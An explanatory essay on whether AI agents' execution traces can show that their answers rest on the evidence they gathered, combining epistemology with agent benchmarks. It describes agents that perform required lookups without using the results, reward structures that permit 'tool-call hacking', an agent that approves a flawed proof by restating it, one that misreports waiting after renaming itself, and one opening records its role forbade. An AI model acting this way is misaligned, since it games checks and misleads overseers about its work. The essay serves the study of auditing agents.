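# Can an execution trace show that an agent's conclusion rests on its evidence?

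## What is an execution trace, and what does it mean for a conclusion to rest on evidence?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like search the web, open files, query a database or run a program, and chooses its next step based on the results. Most agents leave a record of these steps, called an execution trace, which includes the instructions, the tool requests and their results, any reasoning the model wrote down, and the final answer. Developers read traces to find bugs, and auditors read them to check that an agent looked at the evidence before it answered. Whether a trace can also show that the answer rests on that evidence is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, because philosophers have argued since at least the 1970s about what it takes for a person to believe something for a reason.

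### The agent loop and its record

Agents use different tools but share a basic loop, which Bolin (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program around the model (the "harness") combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, a request such as "list the files in this folder". The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model replies with a final message, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

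Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, put the loop into symbols. The agent has a task $x$ and access to some data $E$. At step $i$ it makes a call $u_i$, which runs against the data and returns an observation $o_i$. After $n$ steps it gives an answer $a$:

$$\tau = (u_1, o_1, \dots, u_n, o_n), \qquad o_i = \mathrm{Exec}(u_i, E), \qquad a = \pi_\theta(x, \tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the core of the trace, which includes the calls and observations but not the instructions, written reasoning or answer. The agent is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers set by training. The data $E$ appear only in the observations, so they can affect the answer only through the observations. But the answer is also a function of $\theta$, which contains the model's prior knowledge, everything it learned in training. A correct answer might therefore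 come entirely from the observations, entirely from prior knowledge, or from both.

Real traces often contain less than this. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specify what a program should log when it calls a model or a tool. As of April 2026, they required the record of a tool call to include the name of the operation and recommended including the name of the tool. Recording the arguments the model sent and the result that came back was opt-in. By default, the conventions left out instructions, inputs and outputs, on the grounds that such content is sensitive and often large. A log under those defaults would show that an agent had called a database, but not what the database returned.

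Codex keeps more, but its record also has gaps. Bolin shows that the model's reasoning comes back to the user's machine as a short summary plus an encrypted block. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, which also includes an encrypted part. After that, the model may no longer have all of an observation that an auditor can still find in full in an old log.

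A careful developer could close most of these gaps by logging everything that goes into the model and everything that comes out. The log would still omit the computation that leads from the prompt to the reply. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, point out that the model's written reasoning is another output, not an observation of the process that produced the answer. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on something it never mentions. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a far more ambitious record than an ordinary trace. He calls it "thought logging", a running list of the most relevant things that a system believes, wants and considers probable, and regards it as a long-term project.

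### Order 4417

For example, a customer asks a shop's customer-service agent whether order 4417 arrived late. The agent queries the order database, reads "promised 3 May, delivered 6 May", and answers "late".

The agent may have compared the two dates. Or it may have assumed, from the question alone, that people who ask about late orders are right, and made the lookup only because its instructions require one before every answer. In the second case, the dates were in the prompt but did not affect the answer. The trace has the same call, observation and answer either way, even if the developer kept every word. In Zhang and Li's notation, $x$, $\tau$ and $a$ are all identical, and the difference is in $\pi_\theta$, which the trace does not include.

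The presuming agent will usually give the right answer, because most customers who ask such a question probably do have a late parcel. A test on typical orders would therefore score it well. It goes wrong when a customer has misremembered the promised date, which is the case the shop wanted the lookup to catch. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, makes the general point that recorded runs reveal what evidence was available before an agent acted, but not how sensitive the agent was to it.

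### Having a reason and believing for that reason

Epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge and justified belief, has similar cases. Moore (2023), in *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*, describes two jurors who hear the same testimony. The first concludes from it that the defendant is innocent. The second stays undecided and, being superstitious, reads his horoscope. He finds advice there to think well of others, and because of that advice he also concludes that the defendant is innocent. The defendant is innocent, so both jurors have a true belief and good evidence for it, but only the first believes it because of the evidence.

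Philosophers distinguish two kinds of justification. A person has *propositional* justification for a claim when she has reasons that justify it, even if her belief rests on something else. She has *doxastic* justification (from the Greek for belief) when she believes the claim for those reasons. Both jurors have propositional justification for the verdict, but the superstitious one lacks doxastic justification.

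The missing element is basing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines as the relation that holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the person holds the belief for that reason. On the usual view, a belief has to rest on a reason to be justified, but that is not enough, since the reason may be a bad one. The second juror's belief, for example, rests on the horoscope, which is a bad reason. The presuming agent's answer rests on the wording of the question and whatever the model has learned about the people who ask it. Since even these conclusions have a basis, the shop needs to know whether the agent's conclusion rests on the order record in particular.

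Moore can stipulate what went on in the second juror's head, but someone reading an agent's trace cannot do the same for the agent. The trace is like a court transcript that shows both jurors sat through the testimony and voted to acquit, but not why they voted that way.

Philosophers explain in three main ways what makes a reason the one for which somebody holds a belief. On causal accounts, which are dominant according to Moore, the reason must cause or sustain the belief in an appropriate way. On doxastic accounts, the believer must also have a meta-belief that the reason is a good one for holding the belief. On counterfactual accounts, the test is whether the reason would have produced the belief in suitable circumstances. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) summarises a related dispositional version, in which the test is whether the believer would tend to revise or drop the belief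 if they lost the reason.

All of these accounts concern beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have any. This is a problem on Moore's account, since he argues that basing holds only between mental states. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a model trained purely to predict text may have no beliefs even if its internal states represent the world. Their reason is that a false belief is defective because it is false, whereas a state of such a model is defective only if it leads to bad predictions. They allow that further training for truthfulness can change this. By contrast, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews the main theories of belief and finds that almost all of them suggest that language agents can have beliefs. We can address the question about order 4417 without settling this disagreement. Chalmers suggests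 speaking of "generalized propositional attitudes", a category broad enough to include a thermostat that represents the room as being at 60 degrees, which avoids some of the debate over minds. Attributing beliefs in this broader sense also has some predictive value. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently framed questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three domains, one of them screening patients for kidney disease. From some of a model's responses they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In this functional sense, an agent believes that order 4417 was late if it gives that answer and its other behaviour in the run fits, for instance if it would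 also approve a refund for late delivery. The restriction to one run matters because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes, models' beliefs are less stable than those of humans or animals and shift easily with context.

### Support, derivation, influence and use

Engineers also face the jurors' problem, and they can state much of it without the word "belief". Wang and colleagues propose turning a trace into a graph. Its nodes are artifacts (such as documents, tool outputs and claims) and events (such as tool calls and reasoning steps). Each link is labeled to show how one node bears on another. The nine labels are grouped into four families by the kind of test that establishes a link.

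To judge whether a record supports a conclusion, annotators compare the content of the two. The record supports the conclusion if, taken as true, it raises the warrant for that conclusion above a threshold the annotators fixed beforehand. For example, "promised 3 May, delivered 6 May" supports "order 4417 was late", and would do so even if no agent had ever opened the record. An agent can also cite a record, have it in its prompt, or even change its answer because of it when the record does not support the answer.

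An answer derives from a record if the agent produced the answer by transforming the record, for example by copying, summarising or aggregating it. The survey explicitly excludes cases where a model answers from prior knowledge while a document happens to be in its prompt.

A step causally depends on a record if the step would have gone differently had the record been absent or different. Procedural use is the weakest of the four relations and means only that the harness supplied the record to the step. Here is how the four relations apply to the two versions of the shop's agent.

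| Relation to the order record | What settles it | Agent that compared the dates | Agent that presumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Reading the record and the answer | Holds | Holds |
| Derivation | Whether the answer came from transforming the record | Holds | Fails |
| Causal dependence | Changing the record and running the agent again | Holds | Fails |
| Procedural use | The log | Holds | Holds |

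The agents match on the two relations that an outsider can check from a full trace, and differ on the two that bear on basing. Annotators can often infer derivation, one of the latter two, by comparing contents, but this doesn't help when the answer is as short as "late". A correct comparison of the dates would yield "late", so an annotator would probably mark both answers as derived.

For the most part, one of these relations can hold without another. Suppose the lookup also returned a note that the customer had complained twice, and the agent answered "late" because of the note. The answer then depends on the note, although the note does not establish that the parcel was late and "late" does not restate it. Wang and colleagues treat this pattern, in which a tool output changes a decision without justifying it, as one of the two cases on which annotators most often disagree. The right labels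 for it are often use and dependence, without support or derivation.

Or suppose the agent muddled the dates and answered "three days early". That answer derives from the record, but the record does not support it. An answer can also derive from the record without depending on it. An agent might work out "late" from the dates but also have a standing instruction to side with the customer, so that it would have answered "late" whatever the dates were.

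At least in the survey's scheme, a step can depend on an artifact only if the harness supplied it, so dependence implies use. But a step can use an artifact without depending on it. For example, it may take in ten retrieved passages and depend on only one.

The order of events is only limited evidence that one step depended on another. The survey rejected a label meaning "came after". Timestamps already record that the lookup preceded the answer, as it did for both versions of the agent, and a step can directly follow another in a log without depending on it.

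Basing is not among the nine labels, but a first definition could combine two of them. A conclusion would be based on the record if the record supports it and it depends on the record. This definition classifies both agents correctly. It may be too broad, since a reason can support a belief and also cause it, but in a way too strange to count as basing. It may also be too strict, since it excludes an agent that used the record but would have reached the same answer without it.

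The second half of that definition is also hard to establish from a log. Wang and colleagues label each link by its origin: the harness emitted it, a person or model judged it afterwards, or the agent asserted it. Links recording use always come from the harness. The agent's own assertions, such as a citation or a stated rationale, are the weakest. A link recording that a step's behaviour depended on a record is always a judgement made afterwards, which requires someone to replay the run, remove or corrupt an input, or track how information flowed through the system. A graph of order 4417 drawn from the log alone would therefore contain no such link for either agent, which would mean only that nobody had established one.

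## What do structural checks on a trace test?

A structural check tests which steps a trace contains, in what order and about which items, but not whether those steps influenced the conclusion. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the simplest. In its example, an airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. A customer asks to cancel, saying he booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking date. If he told the truth, the airline's database ends up as it should, and a test of the final state would pass. The check uses program code that enforces the airline's rules to identify the required lookup, then searches the trace up to the cancellation for that lookup or another that returns the same fact. Depending on the model, agents skipped a required lookup but still reached the right outcome in 8 to 17% of the runs in which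 they changed a booking.

Developers often give this kind of review to a second language model, known as an LLM judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested such judges by planting a single fault in copies of research agents' runs and checking whether each judge scored the original higher. Each of the 14 judges did so in fewer than 55% of pairs, whether the faults were in the reasoning, the tool use or the final report. Ties counted as misses, so a low success rate does not mean that a judge preferred the faulty copies. The judges included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better. Still, a judge that cannot tell the two versions apart is not much use as a supervisor, and an ordinary program is enough for checks like the airline's.

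### GroundEval

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the judge with a contract that a program can apply. An adapter runs the agent in its usual software and records its tool calls, what they returned and the final answer. GroundEval drafts the contract from this run, listing what an agent must check, which evidence is off limits, and which dates and access rights apply. A person must then correct the draft, because it covers only what came up in that run. The program can then score any later run against the contract, whatever path the agent took. The same trace and contract always produce the same score.

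Flynt tested this on a simulated company with 72 people, nine systems (including Slack, Jira and email) and a log of 22,530 events over 60 days. The right answers are known because the simulator generated the log. The 96 questions fall into three tracks.

*Silence* is about things that may not have happened. For example, did anyone write a postmortem (a report on what went wrong) after a particular customer complaint was escalated? For a "no" to count, it must be correct and the agent must have searched the places where a postmortem would be.

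*Perspective* is about what a particular person could have known at a particular time. If the question is whether Morgan could have known on 5 March that a client was likely to leave, a report dated 12 March doesn't count as evidence, even if it is accurate. GroundEval flags every tool call that tries to access information from after the date in question or information the person's role doesn't allow them to see.

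The *Counterfactual* track covers questions about causes in the company's history, such as whether the postmortem would have come sooner if staff had resolved the complaint earlier. Two events count as cause and effect only if they share an identifier, such as a ticket number. The agent has to name both events and say which caused the other and by what mechanism, and its trace has to show that it retrieved evidence for both events. Despite its name, the track doesn't test whether changing the agent's evidence would change its answer.

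Each run gets an answer score and a trajectory score, both between 0 and 1, which GroundEval combines:

$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{traj}})(1 - v)^2$$

$v$ is the fraction of the agent's tool calls that broke the rules on access and dates. The trajectory weight $w_t$ is 0.7 for Silence, 0.6 for Perspective and 0.5 for Counterfactual, and $w_a$ is the remainder. An agent that breaks the rules on half its calls loses three quarters of its score.

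Flynt's main example is a Silence question that asks whether anyone created a page involving Jamie in Confluence, the company's internal wiki, on 2 March 2026. Someone had, and the page was among the eleven items in the contract's search space. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, never opened it. It replied that Jamie had created no such page and that a colleague had made the relevant one, and it cited a real-looking meeting and another wiki page. GroundEval's answer score was 0.000. Flynt also gave the question and this reply to two LLM judges. ChatGPT-5.5 scored the reply 0.85, and Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.90 and credited the agent with having checked "all Confluence activity on that date".

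This result is less damaging to LLM judges than it looks, because Flynt showed them neither the trace nor the right answer, so they could not have found out that the agent had skipped the page. The score of 0.000 is for the answer, which was false, so anyone with the answer key would have given it zero without opening the trace. The other score, 0.273, came from the trace and makes the combined score 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191. The trace is still useful because it locates the mistake. The agent claimed that something did not exist without opening the page that would have disproved the claim.

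In one Counterfactual example, the agent had to determine whether staff would have written a summary of an outside contact if nobody had opened a certain incident. The agent opened the incident's ticket, which listed the decisive Slack thread connecting the two. It did not follow the link, and it concluded that the events were unrelated because their topics differed. Its trajectory score was 0.637 and its answer score was 0.062.

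Flynt also gave the same model all 96 questions without any tools. It scored 0.200 on Perspective, 0.220 on Counterfactual and 0.487 on Silence. With tools to access the company's records, its answer scores were 0.214, 0.063 and 0.359, which is barely higher on Perspective and lower on the other two. Flynt attributes the no-tools scores on Perspective and Counterfactual largely to patterns in the questions' wording. An agent with tools sees the same wording, so even when it searches and then answers correctly, the search may not have contributed to the answer.

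### The Evidence Ledger

Wrong actions can cost more than wrong answers, and SafeActBench, the benchmark introduced in *From Evidence to Action*, applies structural checks to actions such as issuing refunds, sending documents and changing records. For each action $a$, the researchers wrote down a set $\mathcal{R}(a)$ of facts that an agent needs to establish first. The agent never sees this list. If $K(a)$ is the set of facts it has established by the time it acts, the rule amounts to:

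$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \mathcal{R}(a) \subseteq K(a)$$

An action is supported if and only if the agent establishes every required fact before taking it. This is stricter than requiring that the evidence favour the action, because the agent must also have obtained that evidence in time. For example, before refunding charge C2 as a duplicate, the agent must establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. If the agent never checked these facts, the refund is unsupported, even if it was permitted, went to the right customer and succeeded.

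The program that applies the rule keeps an Evidence Ledger, a running list of established facts. Each entry records which tool call the fact came from and which item it describes. Suppose charges C1 and C2 are both for \$49.99, but the agent looks up only C1. The ledger then has no amount for C2, so the program rejects a \$49.99 refund of C2, even though the amount is correct. A check that only looked for an earlier lookup of any charge would accept the refund. The program also rejects out-of-date evidence. When the researchers replaced valid evidence with evidence about the wrong item (20 cases) or an old state (30 cases), the program rejected all 50.

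The same bookkeeping covers values that one action returns and a later one needs. If a refund returns the identifier R42, and the agent must quote it when notifying the customer, the R42 it quotes must come from that refund. In one successful run, DeepSeek-V4 sent a medical specimen to a laboratory in five steps. It registered custody, issued a label, dispatched a courier, recorded the receipt and created a follow-up task. Each step after the first needed an identifier that the previous step had returned, and the agent passed on all four correctly.

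When the correct outcome is to take no action, SafeActBench requires *investigated non-action*, meaning the agent must complete the relevant lookups and then stop without acting. An immediate refusal does not count. If a necessary fact is missing but the agent could still obtain it, it should keep looking. In one case, a customer wanted a backdated refund for a subscription, and no proof of cancellation was available. Claude Opus 5 made the required lookups and issued no refund, but failed because it labeled its decision "block" instead of the expected "defer".

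The benchmark has 656 cases in six fields, from customer service to healthcare. In 86 of them, the agent only judges a proposed action. In the other 570, it has to investigate for itself, which takes six or seven specified lookups on average and as many as 17. The researchers tested five models in two harnesses each and ran every case three times in each of the ten configurations.

| Setting | Condition for success | Cases | Success across the ten configurations |
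|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | Correct verdict on a proposed action | 86 | 77.9–97.7% |
| Investigated non-action | Complete the investigation, then do not act | 175 | 34.3–72.6% |
| Single action | Establish the evidence, then take one correct action | 131 | 31.3–61.1% |
| Chain of actions | Evidence before each action, and real results passed along | 132 | 12.1–65.2% |
| Branching actions | The same, in any order the dependencies allow | 132 | 34.1–65.9% |

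Overall, the best configuration, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, fully succeeded in 67.2% of cases, and the worst, GLM-5.2 in ZCode, in 37.7%. Yet GLM in ZCode tied for best at judging proposed actions, at 97.7%, so how well an agent judges evidence it is given is a poor guide to whether it will collect that evidence itself. On the same 100 single-action cases, three configurations correctly approved the action 95 to 99% of the time when the researchers supplied the evidence and a proposed action, but succeeded only 28 to 52% of the time when they had to gather the evidence and act for themselves.

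In single-action runs where the agent attempted an action, 37.0 to 66.9% of first attempts came before the required evidence was complete. Runs whose first attempt came after that point succeeded 93.2 to 100% of the time in nine configurations and 83.3% of the time in the tenth.

These figures cannot establish that agents use evidence well once they have it. Acting is correct in all the single-action cases, so an agent that made all the lookups, ignored what they revealed about whether the action was allowed, and went ahead anyway would still succeed if it filled in the right values. The runs with complete evidence may also come from easier cases. And complete evidence did not always lead to the right values. In one run with a complete ledger, GPT-5.6 was asked to submit a bibliography, read a record that gave the identifier as "cites_filtered_v3", and then submitted "cset_filtered_61".

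The program accurately judges whether the evidence available before an action supported it. Human reviewers examined 300 of its verdicts on actions from real runs and disagreed with 3 of the 150 acceptances and 2 of the 150 rejections. But the reviewers were judging the same thing as the program, so their agreement does not show whether the agent used the evidence.

### Failed and passed checks

A failed check can show that an answer does not rest on a particular piece of evidence. Suppose the shop's agent answers that order 4417 was late, and its trace has no lookup of the order. The answer is a function of the task $x$ and the observations $\tau$, $a = \pi_\theta(x, \tau)$. If nothing in $x$ or $\tau$ came from the order record, then a different record would have left the prompt unchanged, and the probability of each possible answer would have been the same. The answer therefore does not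 rest on that record. By the same argument, a refund cannot rest on a record the agent opened after issuing it.

The argument holds only if the log is complete. As Flynt points out, evidence that a developer wrote into the prompt template never appears as a tool call. The argument also requires that the record's contents did not reach the prompt by another route. An agent that never opened order 4417 may still have seen it in a list of this week's late deliveries that somebody compiled from the same database.

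A failed check also doesn't mean that the agent guessed. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) planted faults in databases and asked agents to trace a symptom back to its source. In one example, a dashboard reports daily revenue of \$124 million instead of \$127 million because of out-of-date exchange rates. Two agents correctly name the table of rates as the source. One has inspected the rates and the payments that depend on them, and the other has read little more than the dashboard figure and a log. *DataTrace* counts a correct answer as grounded if the agent inspected at least half of the items on an accepted path from fault to symptom, and otherwise calls it a lucky guess. On average, the seven models found the right source 48% of the time, and 18% of a model's correct answers were lucky guesses by this definition.

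But luck may have played little part in these 75 lucky guesses. All of them were among the 326 correct answers in cases with an explicit error, and none were among the 105 correct answers in cases where a figure was wrong without any error message. In a pilot with renamed columns, the error message revealed the offending column, and GPT-5 found the source every time, though it usually inspected too little to count as grounded. Those answers probably rested on the error message, which is evidence, but not the evidence the check required. An agent may also find a sound route that the benchmark's designers did not list. Kwok and colleagues identify 7 of 64 tasks in which an agent that followed a single shortest route could fall below the threshold.

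Sometimes a failed check does suggest that the agent used prior knowledge. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a web agent that was asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It reached a search page with loosely related results, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and reported that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, a claim that appeared on none of the screens it had seen. The answer sounded plausible because the model could put it together from its training. Unlike GroundEval and SafeActBench, EVIDENT uses an LLM judge to compare claims with screenshots. The judge agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of labels.

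Other failures don't show whether the agent relied on the evidence it opened. One of Flynt's Perspective questions was whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion. The agent opened meeting transcripts that her role does not allow her to read, and GroundEval counted seven violations. For a company worried about access, those violations are enough to fail the run. But they show only that the agent opened the transcripts, and its stated reason for answering "yes" was that Patty had attended a meeting with the people involved.

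Passing any of these checks doesn't show that an agent relied on its evidence. The Evidence Ledger would have the same entries for the agent that compared the dates of order 4417 and the agent that assumed the customer was right, and both would pass. *From Evidence to Action* says of the available information and the agent's recorded steps, "Neither establishes what the model internally relied on." To learn more about that, the researchers had to withhold records and run the agents again. Wang and colleagues draw only a "candidate" link in their graphs, marking a possible contribution, when content could have passed from a record to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the record supports or undermines the claim.

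Checking the evidence more closely would not distinguish the two agents either. NIST, the US standards agency, describes one of its projects in *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*. The project tests whether a cited source supports a claim, whether the text conveys the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for the agent's conclusion. The presuming agent could cite the order record and pass all three tests, because the dates show that the parcel was late.

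Returned values are a partial exception. If the arbitrary identifier R42 appears only in the refund's result, an agent that puts R42 in its notification almost certainly got it from there. That shows where the identifier came from, but not why the agent decided to issue the refund.

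## How can an agent pass such a check without using what it gathered?

Suppose the shop requires only that its agent do a lookup before every conclusion. The agent that presumed the parcel in order 4417 was late passes, because it queried the database before it answered. An agent that queried a different order would pass too. Each requirement the shop adds excludes some, but not all, cases of empty compliance, in which an agent performs the required steps but what it gathers has no bearing on its answer.

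### Stricter rules

The shop could start by requiring a lookup of order 4417 itself, much as the Evidence Ledger rejects facts about the wrong charge. Some agents would often fail this check. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two agents that answer questions about small objects in large photographs and can crop and enlarge part of the picture. When the agents answered correctly, at least one crop contained the object only 57% of the time for DeepEyes and 43% for Pixel-Reasoner. Both agents have the full photograph from the start, so they may have found the object there, or they may have guessed from the answer options.

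A request for the right record can still fail, for instance if the database times out or returns an empty page, so the shop should also require that the record came back. Otherwise, an agent may continue as if it had the record. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) replaced the text that a search tool returned with the single word "content". In the example they print, a research agent called DeepResearcher reasoned that it had found the information and moved on to its next check. They report seeing this pattern consistently, but give no rate.

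Next, the shop could require the answer to quote the record, such as "promised 3 May, delivered 6 May". This catches agents that work from what they expect a record to contain. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave a model a file with a flawed mathematical proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the flawed step in its correct, familiar form without mentioning the change. Comparing a required quotation with the file would have exposed the substitution. But the shop's presuming agent can copy both dates without comparing them.

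Finally, the shop could require the agent to write out its inference, such as "6 May is later than 3 May, so the order was late." Somebody then has to judge whether the inference is valid, which goes beyond a structural check. The presuming agent can still pass by deciding on "late" first and then writing a sound argument for it.

| Rule | What it excludes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup precedes the answer | Answering with no lookup | Looking up some other order |
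| The lookup is of order 4417 | Looking up the wrong order | A request that fails or returns nothing |
| The record came back | Failed and empty requests | Receiving the dates and disregarding them |
| The answer quotes the dates | Leaving the dates out or misreporting them | Copying the dates next to an answer already chosen |
| The answer derives "late" from the dates | Quoting dates that do not support the answer | Writing a valid argument for an answer already chosen |

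The strictest rule is still useful because it protects the shop against a wrong answer about the delivery, whatever the agent's grounds. If the parcel had arrived on 2 May, an agent that insisted on "late" would have to misquote the record or argue badly from it, and the check would catch either. But when the record agrees with what the agent presumed, the agent's trace can match the honest agent's word for word, and no stronger rule about the trace will distinguish them.

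### Vacuous satisfaction

Engineers who verify computer chips have a similar problem. They write a specification in logic and use software to prove that a design meets it in every possible run. A typical specification is that every request eventually receives a grant:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{request} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{grant})$$

Here $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "now or at some later time". A design with a fault that blocks all requests satisfies this formula, because the formula only constrains what happens after a request. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the specification holds for a reason unrelated to its purpose. Software can detect it by replacing part of the formula and checking again. In the faulty design, the formula would still hold if any other statement replaced "grant", even one that is always false, which shows that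 "grant" does not affect the result.

Agents can satisfy some rules vacuously in this sense. For example, an agent satisfies "a lookup precedes every answer" if it never answers, and "every quotation matches the record" if it quotes nothing. SafeActBench guards against one such case by requiring agents to investigate before they decline to act.

The presuming agent's pass on order 4417 is different, because the agent did look up the order before answering. If we replace "looked up the order" with a statement that is always false, the rule fails, so every part of the rule affects the result. The content of the record has no effect, and the rule does not mention it. The comparison with chip design therefore supports the idea that a pass may have nothing to do with a rule's purpose, but the standard detection method does not work here. The nearest equivalent would be to keep the rule, change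 the dates in the record and run the agent again. An auditor may also have only a single trace, whereas a chip verifier has a model of the design that covers all its runs.

### Searching for confirmation

Empty compliance can happen in three ways. The agent may settle on its conclusion first and search only for confirmation. It may read a result and ignore it. Or it may perform a step only to satisfy a rule, a prompt or a training reward. These can overlap. The shop's agent, for example, assumed the parcel was late and did the lookup because its instructions required one.

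*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) looks for confirmation-seeking in agents that search for answers to hard questions. Its analysis uses a fixed library in which annotators have marked the documents that support each answer. For every search query, the researchers traced where the key information first appeared. They attributed the query to the model if that information first appeared in the model's reasoning, and to retrieval if it first appeared in a search result. In every model they analysed, more than half of the queries came from the model, and the share rose during the search, passing 60% in later rounds.

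An agent can start from a hypothesis and still base its conclusion on evidence. When a doctor suspects an infection and orders a blood test, her diagnosis rests on the test if a negative result would change it. An agent's search is empty compliance only if no result could have changed its conclusion.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed every supporting document from the library, leaving only irrelevant and misleading ones. They compared the agents' scores with those of the same models answering from memory without tools. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. On average, the six models solved 26.1% of questions from memory and 6.2% when searching the altered library. All six did worse with the search, and MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

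*LiveBrowseComp* interprets this as evidence that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses. But an agent that had fixed its answer in advance would have scored about the same in both conditions. The large drop suggests that what the agents found, or failed to find, affected their answers. They often seem to have abandoned answers they could have produced from memory, either because they found no confirmation or because a document misled them.

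Differences in the instructions may also explain some of the gap. The prompt for answering from memory instructed models to make their best educated guess and commit to it, while the standard prompt for search agents required rigorous research and cross-checking. An agent that follows the second prompt by declining to give an answer it cannot verify scores zero.

The benchmark's own 335 questions are much harder to answer from memory because each depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built the set. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, they averaged between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51 to 77% on the older BrowseComp questions. People found the two sets about equally hard, solving 31% and 30%. A correct answer to one of the new questions therefore probably depends on something the agent retrieved, which a rule about lookups couldn't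 establish for the older questions.

Stronger evidence that agents sometimes reach a conclusion before they look comes from a study of agents that crop photographs. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a model gave each answer option before a crop, after it, and after a substitute crop of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture. They labelled a run "calling without looking" if the correct option already led its nearest rival by more than 0.95 before the first crop, or if no crop raised that lead by at least 0.01 more than its substitute did. On a standard set of visual search questions, 35 to 73% of runs met this definition, depending on the model. In about 58% of those runs, the model had already committed to its final answer in the reasoning it wrote before a call, compared with about 28% of runs where the crops helped and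 the model stopped at a sensible point.

Those numbers probably overstate how often the crops could not have mattered. The substitute crops were irrelevant, not contradictory, and a model that is nearly certain may still change its answer when a crop contradicts it. In some of these runs, the model may have been like the doctor whose test came back as she expected.

### Reading a result and ignoring it

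*LiveBrowseComp* also measured how often agents used the evidence when a search returned a document that supported the answer. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. This happened 24.7% of the time with GLM-5.1, 30.8% with MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% with Kimi-K2.5 and 32.2% with DeepSeek v3.2.

This measure counts whether an agent mentions a document, so it can err in both directions. It could count a document as used when the agent brought it up only to dismiss it, and it would miss one that the agent relied on silently or ten rounds later. An agent would also have little reason to mention a second document that repeated what it had learned from the first. The figures do show that a check for whether the right document came back would pass many retrievals that had no visible effect on the agent's next steps, but they don't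 establish that more than two thirds of the supporting evidence had no influence.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, annotated by the model Claude. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the crucial error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. In one run, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the observations it received contained evidence of the mistake.

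The sample contains only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents neglect evidence in general. The annotation scheme also has a category for evidence that was in the log but that no agent saw, so agents may never have read some of the 88%.

An agent can also be right to disregard a result. *ToolGate* (2026) asked agents that work with images for an immediate answer before and after a tool call. Most calls made no difference to the answer. The agent may have ignored the result, or the result may have matched its answer. In 309 sampled calls, the agent had the right answer beforehand and the tool then returned something wrong. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these calls (13.9%). In the rest it kept the right answer, and a rule requiring every result to change something would have penalised it.

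### Performing a step because something demands it

Ma and colleagues use the term "tool-call hacking" for agents that learn to make tool calls that earn a reward in training, without depending on what the tools return. They argue that the usual reward invites it:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1 - \lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ rewards well-formed reasoning and tool calls, $R_{\text{answer}}$ rewards a correct final answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. An agent that makes a well-formed call, ignores the result and answers correctly from prior knowledge gets the same reward as one that derived the answer from the result, so training on this reward cannot favour the second agent.

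The argument is sound, but it shows only that the reward permits empty calls. To show that a reward produces them, researchers would need to train two copies of a model identically except for the reward, then measure how much the returned content influences each copy's answers. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is limited and does not meet that standard.

Some experiments show that rewards affect whether agents call tools at all. *FaithEyes* (2026) compared two ways of rewarding a model for helpful tool use. When the model received the bonus only for runs that ended in a correct answer, its average number of tool calls dropped sharply toward zero and never recovered. Giving the bonus regardless of the answer prevented this drop. Hou and colleagues similarly found that rewarding their model only for accuracy eventually led it to reason in text without tools. Neither result shows that a model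 ignores what it gets back from the calls that a reward encourages.

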